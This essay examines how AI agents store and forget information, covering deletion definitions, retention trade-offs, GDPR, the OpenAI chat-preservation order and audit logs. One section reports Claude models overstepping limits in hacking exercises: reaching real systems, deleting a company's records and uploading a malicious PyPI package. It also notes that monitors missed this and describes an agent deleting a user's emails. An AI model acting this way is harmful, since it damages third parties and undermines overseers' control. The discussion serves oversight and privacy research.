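# Whether AI agents should forget, and how forgetting could be trained and verified

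## What an agent keeps and what counts as forgetting

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment form. Developers have usually built agents to reset after each task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that instead serve the same person or organisation for weeks or months. These agents keep preferences, records of finished work, open commitments, permissions and login credentials, any of which can change what the agent does next. Across the 435 works in the survey, researchers have paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving this material than to governing it or giving it up.

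Users ask agents to delete a leaked home address, a medical record or an outdated preference. Providers, the companies or people who run agents and control their storage, have legal duties to delete personal data. But an agent that forgets too much is of little use, and providers must keep some records because a court may need them. Deciding whether an agent should forget something, or checking that it has, requires knowing where the information is stored and what "forget" means.

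### One home address

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a desk and gives their home address, 14 Alder Street, for the delivery. The address first sits in the context window, the text the model can read while it produces its next reply. The model itself does not change. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide to AI memory, describes a model "being handed its notes again and again". With each new message, the application sends the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, back to the model. When the session ends, the context window empties, but the chat history, the saved transcript, still contains the address word for word.

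Many agents also have a persistent memory, meaning information stored outside the model and made available to it in later sessions. Software extracts facts from the transcript, such as "The user lives at 14 Alder Street." Another step may compress the whole conversation into a summary, such as "Ordered a desk for the user's flat on Alder Street." Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* that some systems hold the same information simultaneously as raw conversation turns, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

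To find the right entry later, the system often stores an embedding beside each text. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user asks for a nearby pharmacy, the system computes an embedding of the question and fetches the entries with the closest embeddings, so it can find the user's address even if the question doesn't contain the word "address". Loomba and Leong give the example of a request for dinner recommendations that brings up an old note about a gluten allergy. Nobody can read 14 Alder Street off an embedding at a glance, but the numbers were computed from that address, and they stay in the index until someone removes them as well as the text.

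Information also remains in copies that people rarely think of as memory. The servers that run the model keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from text the model has already processed so that they don't have to process it again. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this cache, along with summaries and pending plans for tool use, among the places where a fact survives after someone has deleted the memory record. Logs that engineers keep for debugging and security may contain the order form as the agent submitted it. The agent may have saved the order confirmation as a file. It may also have turned the successful purchase into a skill, a reusable procedure for the next purchase, with the address filled in as the default.

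The last place is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. An ordinary conversation does not change them. The address gets into the weights only if the provider later trains on the transcript, and after that there is no single entry to delete.

Anything made from the original message, such as the summary, the embedding, the cache entry or the skill, is a derived copy. The courier also has the address. Even without a copy, an agent may be able to infer information from other facts it has stored. For example, it may still be able to work out the user's street from their tram stop and the school opposite their window. Xie and colleagues include in their tests facts that the user never stated and that follow only from two or more others.

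### Reading and writing

Xie and colleagues describe an agent with memory by two operations, one that reads and one that writes:

a_t = π(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t))

M_(t+1) = WRITE(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)

At turn t of a conversation, the user sends the message u_t. The working context W_t holds the recent turns of the current session, and M_t is the persistent memory at that turn. The retrieval function R takes M_t and u_t and returns the memory entries relevant to the message. The language model π, whose weights stay frozen, produces the reply a_t from u_t, W_t and the retrieved entries. WRITE then takes M_t and what has just happened and produces the memory for the next turn, M_(t+1).

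Suppose the user gives the address at turn 12. M_12 does not contain it, and WRITE adds it to M_13. Three weeks later, in a new session, the user asks for a lamp. W_t holds nothing about Alder Street, so the address has to come from R. R returns it, and π fills in the form. WRITE then stores the lamp order, perhaps with the address in it, so using a memory can create new copies of it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), which has nearly the same pair of equations, stresses this loop. It also stresses that the write step in a well-designed system not only appends but also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

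M_t, as most memory systems define it, does not include server logs, key-value caches or the files of other services, so a system can clear the address from M_t while all of those still contain the address.

### Four things that people call forgetting

The weakest sense of forgetting is not mentioning, where the model still receives the address but leaves it out of its reply. A somewhat stronger sense is not retrieving, where R skips the entry and the model never receives it. Both are forms of non-use, since the address remains in storage. Erasure means that nobody can recover the address or its derived copies from the system. Removal of influence goes further and requires the agent to behave as if it had never had the address. An agent can fail this requirement even if it never repeats the information. After Yao and colleagues redacted a preference that the user had withdrawn, the agent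 never produced the text again but still acted on the preference in 80% of test episodes.

Researchers use "forgetting" inconsistently. In *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), it means lowering the influence of stored content, from partial compression up to archiving, "without destructive deletion". *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface, from deletion. But one of its examples of deletion is Kumiho, a system that hides outdated entries from normal retrieval and keeps every past version for auditing, so an address that a user asked it to delete would still be stored. Research on trained models has the same problem. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should mean removing the influence of specified training data, and complain that papers also apply it to refusals, output filters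 and edited answers.

The kind of forgetting needed depends on who is asking. If a user has moved house, the agent only needs to stop using the old address so that it doesn't send orders there, but a user hiding from a former partner needs the stored information erased.

A data protection authority starts from erasure, the term used in Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The article gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" under certain conditions. Loomba and Leong observe that an agent's saved memories are usually stored where the provider can search them by person, so legally they look much like any other customer database. The law is less settled on derived copies. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, read the GDPR as requiring a company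 to delete the data but not what it has derived from the data. California's privacy act, however, treats inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer as personal information.

An attacker can exploit whatever information remains. Non-use offers little protection. When Yao and colleagues told an agent to forget something and then tried six ways to extract it, they recovered it every time. Someone who steals the database bypasses R and π. An attacker who can only send questions to a trained model may still learn whether a person's data were in the training set, so the data's influence on the weights is a privacy matter even if the model never recites them.

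### The counterfactual standard

In most formal work, a system has forgotten something if it is in the state it would have been in had it never received it. For a running agent, Yao and colleagues imagine a twin that receives the same messages and tool results, except that the one message containing the address arrives without it. A forgetting operation is exact if it turns the real agent's state into the twin's. When the model picks its words partly at random, they instead require the two agents' future behaviour to follow nearly the same probabilities. An agent that also loses things nobody asked it to remove, which is called over-deletion, doesn't match the twin, because the twin still has everything else.

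Garg and colleagues gave the idea a cryptographic form before agents of this kind existed. Their definition has a data collector X, a person Y who sends data and later asks for deletion, and an environment Z, which stands for everyone else. In the real run, Y sends the address and then requests its deletion. In the ideal run, a silent Y_0 takes Y's place and sends nothing at all. At the end of each run, a distinguisher D, which may have unlimited computing power, receives the collector's memory (state_X) and everything the environment saw (view_Z), and answers 1 or 0. The collector complies if, for every D, every Y and every Z that runs in reasonable time,

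|Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the real run] − Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the ideal run]| ≤ ε(λ)

where λ is a security parameter and ε(λ) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. In plain terms, an expert who searches the whole disk and reads all the outside correspondence cannot tell whether the address was ever there.

This requires more of a provider than deleting a database row. If the collector stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size and perhaps its owner. The collector also has to track what it does with each person's data so that it can find everything it must delete. It may pass the data on only if the recipient also honours deletion, and Garg and colleagues offer a weaker, conditional definition for that case. The courier who delivered the desk falls under this conditional version. Yao and colleagues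 face the same limit. Their exact result assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world since it received the fact, because changing the agent's memory cannot undo an action such as the desk's delivery.

The strict definition may also be too strong for practical use. The collector must not even remember that it deleted something, so it cannot keep the deletion receipt that a careful company would want. Garg and colleagues suggest a variant that lets the collector remember that a deletion took place, as long as it loses the content. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) objects that the original definition combines deletion with secrecy from outsiders, and separates the two. Data structures whose layout does not reveal the order of past operations satisfy its version. All of these definitions assume an honest collector. Showing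 that a dishonest one has not kept a secret copy is a different problem.

For trained models the comparison is with retraining. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) starts from the observation that one deletion method always works: remove the record from the dataset and train again from scratch. The trouble is the cost. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore asks for a cheaper procedure whose result nobody can distinguish from a model that never saw the data. In the form that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, a method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

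Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from training without the deleted data. Suppose an auditor has a test for traces of the address, and the test wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of models that never saw it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the test can raise the alarm on at most 1.1% of the models that did see the address and then unlearned it, so it is close to worthless to the auditor. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%. With ε = 5 the factor e^ε is about 148 and the test may catch as many as 99% of them, so the certificate promises almost nothing. A δ of 0.001 would add a tenth of a percentage point to the first two limits. Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured several common unlearning methods that come without a formal guarantee and found that ε was often at least 50.

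The (ε, δ) definition covers only the model, so a provider could meet it perfectly and still have the address in the chat history. The definition also doesn't require the model to get the forgotten item wrong, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out. If the user runs a business from 14 Alder Street and the address appears on public web pages that stay in the training data, the retrained model may well produce it, and then the unlearned model should too.

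The retraining standard protects people whose records are deleted, but it can expose other people's records. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, a system that imitates retraining perfectly lets an attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The attacker only needs to control a few records and keep requesting deletions, because each deletion changes the output in a way that reveals something about the remaining records.

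### The controls in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product keeps chat history separate from saved memories. Saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context, and they last until the user deletes them. A separate setting lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, and what it takes from them can change over time. ChatGPT may also use custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and each control affects only some of the information it can use.

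| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | Mentions in past chats; possibly logs, for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
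| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the memory summary goes | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access from then on | Past chats that already used the app's content |

"Don't mention this again" is non-use, and OpenAI says that this does not delete the source. A user who wants 14 Alder Street gone has to delete the saved memory and the chat where the address first came up, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Garg and colleagues make the data collector responsible for this record-keeping, but here much of it falls to the user, who has no full list of where the information is stored. The memory summary may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it.

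OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The deletion steps apply only to stored data, not to a model that has already trained on the address.

### Choosing to forget and being made to

A user who tells an agent "forget my address" is relying partly on the model and partly on the software around it. The model's tendency to judge that it should forget the address is a disposition, while deletion by the system, whatever the model does, is a mechanism.

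*Uni-Mem* (2026) is an example of a disposition. Its agent has tools for creating, updating and deleting memories and decides when to call them, within limits set by its instructions. It may not delete anything until it has searched the memory and seen relevant results in an earlier step, and it must record every fact the conversation states, even one that seems minor. An agent that followed those instructions would store the address. Expiry dates don't require such judgement. In Foundry, its service for building agents, Microsoft (2026) lets developers set a time-to-live when they create a memory store, and the service then retires older entries automatically. The same update added commands that let users tell an agent to remember or forget something, and the result of these presumably does depend on how well the model understands the request.

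*Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a Microsoft engineering post from October 2026, argues that the four operations in its title are "not four model behaviors" but functions that several parts of a system carry out together. For forgetting, the agent may only request or flag a removal. A policy layer in the application decides what the removal covers, under the company's retention rules or a person's legal request. The memory service removes the entry from the search index, deletes it, traces its derived copies and verifies the result. If a deletion fails, the system tries again, leaves a marker in place of the entry and alerts someone.

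One argument for this design is accuracy. In the post's example, a manager mentioned that a project was due on December 15, the agent stored the date, and the official schedule later moved to November 18. Nothing in the stored note shows that it is out of date, so a better model would not help. The remedy is to discard the note and look up the date.

The division also makes sense for privacy, at least for deletion itself. In the two equations, a disposition belongs to π, while a mechanism belongs to R and WRITE and to the storage beneath them. A model can call a delete tool, but it usually has no access to the server's logs, the backups or the key-value cache, so even a model disposed to forget every time could not erase the data alone. But the mechanism lacks judgement. A 90-day timer will keep the address of someone in hiding for the full 90 days, and it will also delete the address of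 a customer who still orders every week.

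## When an agent should forget and when it must keep a record

The user who is hiding from a former partner wants the agent to delete the address 14 Alder Street within the hour. If the agent has already sent the address to the wrong person, the user will also want to know exactly what it sent, to whom and when, and a court may want to know too. A retention policy, which sets what an agent stores, for how long and what triggers deletion, has to allow for both the deletion and the record.

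### Reasons to forget

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people expect their personal information to travel by the norms of the setting in which they gave it, and that privacy depends on following those norms rather than on secrecy. She set out this theory, called contextual integrity, in 2004 and expanded it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes a flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. A GP may pass a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but passing it to the patient's employer violates the patient's privacy because the employer is the wrong recipient.

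An agent's memory can easily lose these features. A user who books a pregnancy scan through an agent may leave behind an entry that reads "The user is pregnant", with no record of where it came from. A week later, the agent retrieves the entry while drafting a message to the user's manager about holiday dates, and the manager learns of the pregnancy. Either deleting the entry after the booking or keeping medical tasks separate from work tasks would have prevented this. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note that France's council for AI and digital affairs issued on 20 July with the data protection authority, CNIL, recommends this kind of separation, with an isolated memory for each agent and separate sessions for separate uses of the data.

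So contextual integrity supports partitioning memory at least as much as erasing it. It is also harder to apply to an agent than to a GP, because everyone knows roughly what a GP's practice is for, but the same agent may handle someone's shopping, taxes and health. CIANum observes that this breadth makes it difficult to identify an agent's purpose in processing a piece of data.

Theft is a simpler reason to forget, because nobody can steal what a provider has already erased. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four test runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of a hacking exercise. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Across the three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the affected organisations had not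 noticed. An agent's memory may be more valuable to a thief than a customer database, since it can also hold working credentials. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009) argues for forgetting even when no data is stolen. For most of history, it argues, remembering took effort and forgetting was the default, and cheap digital storage has reversed this. In one of its examples, US border officials turned away Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist, in 2006 after a guard searched for his name online and found an article that mentioned his taking LSD in the 1960s. The article was accurate and nobody had leaked it, but it described conduct from some four decades earlier. Mayer-Schönberger proposes that people attach expiry dates to information when they store it. This suits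 an agent's memory rather well because one provider usually controls the store, though it would not have removed a published article held by other people.

### Outdated facts

Old facts can also make an agent worse at its work. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with outdated memories can do worse than an agent with no memory. They ran 50 random streams of 160 tasks each. In every task, the agent picks a tool, finds out whether it worked and updates its memory. The first 40 tasks are stable, and the next 40 introduce light changes. The third 40 are a full reversal, in which the tasks look much as they did before but a different tool is now correct, and the agent gets no notice of the change. The last 40 are a return phase.

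During the reversal, an append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, succeeded on 21.0% of the tasks, and the agent with no memory on 30.9%. Even a crude method that clears the memory after detecting a failure reached 79.6%, and the memory that Zhou and colleagues propose reached 95.0%. Their system files each entry under a key made from the task type, domain and input type, and counts the outcomes for and against it. It moves an entry to an archive that retrieval skips once recent outcomes contradict it often enough, for example when its recent success rate is below 34% over at least three outcomes. The remaining errors cluster in the first few tasks after the reversal begins, before enough failures have accumulated to archive the old entries.

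Simple deterministic programs, not a language model, made the choices in this experiment, so the scores show how much bad notes harm an agent that follows them by rule. Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If an outdated entry turns up with probability ξ, the agent then follows it with probability η, and the correct entries raise the success rate by b, memory is worse than no memory whenever ξη > b. For example, an outdated entry that turns up in half the tasks and is followed 60% of the time lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, so the correct entries must raise it by more than that for memory to help.

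A language model could in principle keep η low by checking its notes, but *Experience Rot* (2026) suggests that experience makes agents check less. It tested six models after an unannounced change to a tool. Agents that had used the tool successfully had stopped checking their results, and they reported failures as successes. With incomplete documentation, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool. The test used a minimal agent with no verification step, so products that check their work may do better.

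*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends a memory that overwrites old values for facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. When a memory returned both the old and new values, agents averaged them, asked the user or picked the outdated one, because no timestamp showed which was newer.

None of these results requires erasure. Zhou and colleagues keep the archived entries for audit and can restore them. An agent will not send the next delivery to an old address in that archive, but a thief could still read the address.

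### Reasons to keep

Overwriting can also erase information the agent may need later. *PACMI* (2026) tested a memory in which a language model rewrites entries in place. It caught every directly outdated entry but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, mostly because the earlier values were gone. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The agent should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi, but perhaps it should still know that the user once lived there.

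Agents also need to remember their own mistakes. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that append to their memory with agents that overwrite it. When a website rejected an action, the overwriting agent's memory still held the error message after two steps in 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. It repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the appending agent.

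Some knowledge exists only in an agent's memory. *Magnolia* (2026) reran computational chemistry tasks with an agent's memory switched on and off. Without memory, the agent missed the project's conventions, which it could not have worked out from chemistry. The same experiment also shows the harm a bad entry can do. The memory once contained an outdated setting, and the agent reproduced it until someone corrected the entry.

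Many users want an agent to know them. Someone with a chronic illness does not want to explain it again in every session. Users asked ChatGPT to save some of the memories it keeps. A provider that deletes such memories for the user's own good replaces the user's judgement about privacy with its own.

Other people may also need the record. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a false memory during one ordinary session, and that it may take effect much later, when nothing else from that session remains. To repair the damage, someone has to find out where the entry came from and which later actions relied on it.

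### A retention rule for a single fact

For an ordinary fact, a provider can weigh the benefit of keeping it against the risk. Suppose the fact is worth b0 on the first day and that this benefit fades exponentially, to b0·e^(−λt) a day after t days. Let r be the daily probability that someone obtains the fact and misuses it, and L the loss if that happens, so that the expected harm is rL a day. The net value of keeping the fact for T days is then

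V(T) = (b0/λ)·(1 − e^(−λT)) − rLT

V grows for as long as the day's benefit exceeds the day's expected harm, and it peaks when the two are equal. Setting b0·e^(−λt) = rL and solving for t gives the best time to delete:

t* = (1/λ)·ln(b0/(rL))

Suppose the user gives the agent the door code so that the courier can deliver the desk. For illustration, let b0 be 5 euros a day and λ be 0.5 a day, so the benefit halves about every 1.4 days. Let r be 0.00001, or one in 100,000 a day, and L be 2,000 euros, so the expected harm is 2 cents a day. Then b0/(rL) is 250, and t* is ln(250)/0.5, or about 11 days. Deleting the code at that point leaves a net benefit of about 9.70 euros. Keeping it for a year reduces that to 2.70 euros, and after 500 days the expected harm has cancelled the whole benefit.

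The result depends far more on λ than on L. If the loss were ten times as large, the provider should delete the code 4.6 days earlier. If the benefit faded ten times more slowly, as it might with a regular customer's address, the provider should wait 110 days instead of 11. This is fairly good news for the provider, because it can measure how long facts stay useful from how often the agent retrieves them, but will mostly have to guess r. For the user in hiding, a loss worth a million euros would bring the expected harm to 10 euros a day. That is more than b0, so the best policy is a filter that stops the agent from storing the address.

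The rule treats every fact as separate, although a single breach can expose the whole memory, and the facts together may reveal more than each does alone. It also assumes that usefulness fades smoothly, but a food allergy may not come up for months and then matter very much. For this reason, *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats deletion as a decision under uncertainty. It proposes that each possible deletion come with an estimate of the entry's long-term value and a measure of how unreliable that estimate is, because the system cannot undo a mistaken deletion. The paper presents a framework but no experiments.

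L may also leave out other people's losses. The door code protects the user's neighbours too, but a provider working out its own L may include only the fine and the lost customers. b0 is often too high. If the agent can ask for the code again, storing it saves only the bother of asking. If that bother is valued at 10 cents a day, t* falls to about three days. Storage can add little when the current session already supplies the answer. In the preference test in *TEPA*, the best memory did no better than no memory across all phases.

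Some claims do not depend on expected value. If the user has a legal right to erasure and uses it on day three, the provider cannot wait until day 11 because that is the optimum. An agent that promised to forget something as part of a bargain cannot delay for that reason either.

### Legal duties to delete and to keep

Two principles in the GDPR limit what personal data a provider may hold and for how long. Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose of the processing requires. Article 5(1)(e) lets a provider keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires, but allows longer periods for public archives, research and statistics. Neither provision specifies a number of days.

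Article 17 also gives individuals the right to have their data erased. This right applies, among other cases, when the company no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on and no other legal ground remains, or when the processing was unlawful. Under Article 17(3), a company may still keep data to the extent it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or official task under EU or national law, for public health, for archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims.

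Article 18 provides an option between keeping and erasing data. In some cases, a person can require a company to store data but do almost nothing else with them. One such case is when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. The user whose agent sent the address 14 Alder Street to the wrong person may be in that position.

CIANum's note confirms that agents fall fully under the GDPR and explains why the regulation is hard to apply to them. A user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent may be unable to check that it is gone from every memory in the system. The user may also not know which agent collected a fact, whether that agent passed it to another service, or which company to ask. CIANum suggests memories of limited size whose entries expire automatically or are replaced by newer ones. It also wants users to be able to see,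 for every task, which data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. A provider cannot do both with a single store, because some of the information needed to reconstruct a task would be in the entries that expire.

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties would not normally apply to an agent that only orders furniture.

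As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. Under an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, these dates become 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. In July 2026, CIANum expected the Act to apply in full in 2027 and noted that it contains no rules specific to agents. EU bodies are also drafting guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR fit together, which CIANum expected by the end of 2026.

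### A court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats for a large share of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright. Wang (2025) recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the publishers first asked in January for all of ChatGPT's output logs to be preserved. Wang, the magistrate judge in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche" order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not told the court whether it would keep those logs voluntarily.

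So on 13 May Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order expressly covered chats that users had asked to delete and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the aim was to find out whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

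OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the order's effects. The company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. The order required it to keep chats from ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and content from most developers who used its models through the API. OpenAI stored this data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts rule out retention, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the replies. In this case, not storing data protected users better than a promise to delete it later.

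OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI continued to hold the logs it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named web domains, wherever their users were. The European exception matters because Article 17(3) allows a company to refuse erasure when EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, but not when only US law does. A company in OpenAI's position would need another ground, such as the exception for legal claims.

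Whether the order was justified depends on how much the deleted chats could have added to the billions that OpenAI already held. In January the judge had found wholesale preservation unnecessary. The publishers later persuaded her by letter that the volume of deleted chats was significant, but that did not mean those chats differed from the rest. A random sample might have settled this with far less intrusion.

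### An agent that can delete its own history

In the copyright case, users and a company wanted deletion, while an opponent wanted evidence. The conflict is harder to resolve when the agent itself controls the deletion, because an agent allowed to delete its own history can destroy the evidence of its mistakes. It can do this without intending to hide anything. For example, it might judge that a failed attempt is clutter, or replace a long transcript with a summary that omits the error.

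Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents shows that an investigation can depend heavily on material that an agent might consider clutter. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case of similar severity.

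If Anthropic had kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, it would have deleted the January record of the fourth incident by the end of July, just before anyone looked for it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation because of the transcripts. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had been too confident in inferring Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

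In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, in a run of about 1,880 actions. Investigators used three kinds of material to reach the new conclusion:

- The model's step-by-step reasoning. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and at action 82 it talked itself out of this.
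- The raw output of its tools. Investigators showed each output on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions.
- The exact context at chosen moments, together with the model itself. Investigators edited the context and ran the model again from there. At one point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its test environment about as often as before.

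A final report by the agent would have contained none of this and would probably have repeated that the exercise was simulated. A summary cannot replace the transcript either. The software compacted the context twice during the run, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. Investigators later asked the model, at many points in the saved transcript, whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. Routine compaction may have altered the model's stated judgement, and investigators could see this only because the full record existed outside the model's context.

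Opus 4.7 deleted records in the real company's systems that it should have left alone. But Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, so the incidents do not show that agents purge records to protect themselves. Anthropic could keep such complete transcripts partly because they came from tests on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. A personal agent's transcripts, by contrast, would be full of addresses and diagnoses.

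### Restricted logs, approval and deletion receipts

One answer is to keep two stores. The agent reads and writes its working memory, where entries can expire or move to an archive. A separate log records what the agent did. The agent cannot read, edit or delete the log, and only named investigators can open it. This keeps the agent from using stale facts or leaking information between settings, because nothing in the log reaches its next task. OpenAI's separate store for the preserved chats shows that a large provider can run such a system.

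It helps the person in hiding much less, because their address is now in a locked store that a thief or a court may still reach. Data protection law also applies to the log, so the log needs its own justified retention period. Removing personal details before logging would help, but it would have ruined Anthropic's comparison of raw tool outputs. A reasonable compromise is to log in proportion to the danger. CIANum suggests classifying an agent's possible actions by risk to decide which need human approval, and a provider could use the same classes for logging. It could keep full transcripts for payments, deletions and messages to strangers, and little more than a time and an action type for a restaurant search.

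The lock on the logs has to be technical, because an instruction to leave them alone might lose its effect as the run continues. Anthropic added a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An agent without permission to write to the log cannot change it, however long the run lasts.

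Requiring approval for deletions is a second safeguard. Sun and colleagues have one component propose a deletion and another decide, with a veto when the estimate is too uncertain. There is some evidence that models need this check. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model responds to each new statement by keeping, rewriting or deleting each of the five most similar stored facts. The model also deleted facts about people and things the new statement did not concern, and for 13.3% of the facts, no version appeared in later search results. CIANum describes an employee of a large technology company who reported that an agent had deleted many of her work emails and that she had struggled to stop it remotely.

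Who should approve a deletion is less clear. *MEMOIR* (2026) uses several judges and retires an entry only if more than 60% of them agree that a newer one replaces it. The retired entry is not erased, so the system can reverse the decision. Its developers have not yet evaluated this feature at scale. Several reviewers can also make the same mistake. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A reviewer should therefore see the entry and the surrounding actions, not just the agent's reason for deleting it.

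The need for approval should also not delay deletions that the user requests. These don't depend on the agent's judgement, so the system can hide the entry at once and erase it after a short fixed period, unless the law requires keeping it. The stricter check should apply to deletions that the agent proposes on its own.

The last proposal is to keep a record that a deletion happened, without the deleted content. Such a receipt might give the time, who requested the deletion, which stores the system cleared and under which rule. Garg and colleagues' variant definition allows this, because it lets the collector remember that it deleted something. An investigator could then see that an agent deleted forty entries ten minutes after a failed payment, and could ask why. But the receipt could not replace the entries. If Mythos 5 had deleted its tool outputs and left perfect receipts, Anthropic would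 have had grounds for suspicion but could not have run its comparison.

Receipts can also reveal too much. "Deleted: messages with a fertility clinic, 3 May" discloses nearly everything that mattered. A provider might instead store a hash, a short code computed from the deleted text, so that an investigator who finds a copy elsewhere can match the two. But a hash doesn't protect something as short as an address, because anyone can hash every house number in Alder Street and see which one matches. Encrypting the log entry and later destroying the key avoids that weakness, but once the key is gone, investigators can't read the entry either.

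## Promising to forget as part of a bargain

One party can also offer deletion to another as part of a trade. An inventor may be willing to show an idea to a company's agent only if the agent will forget it unless the company pays.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Suppose a chemist has found a cheaper way to desalinate water and wants to sell the method to a water company. The company won't pay until it knows the method, which may be worthless. But once the chemist explains it, the company can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

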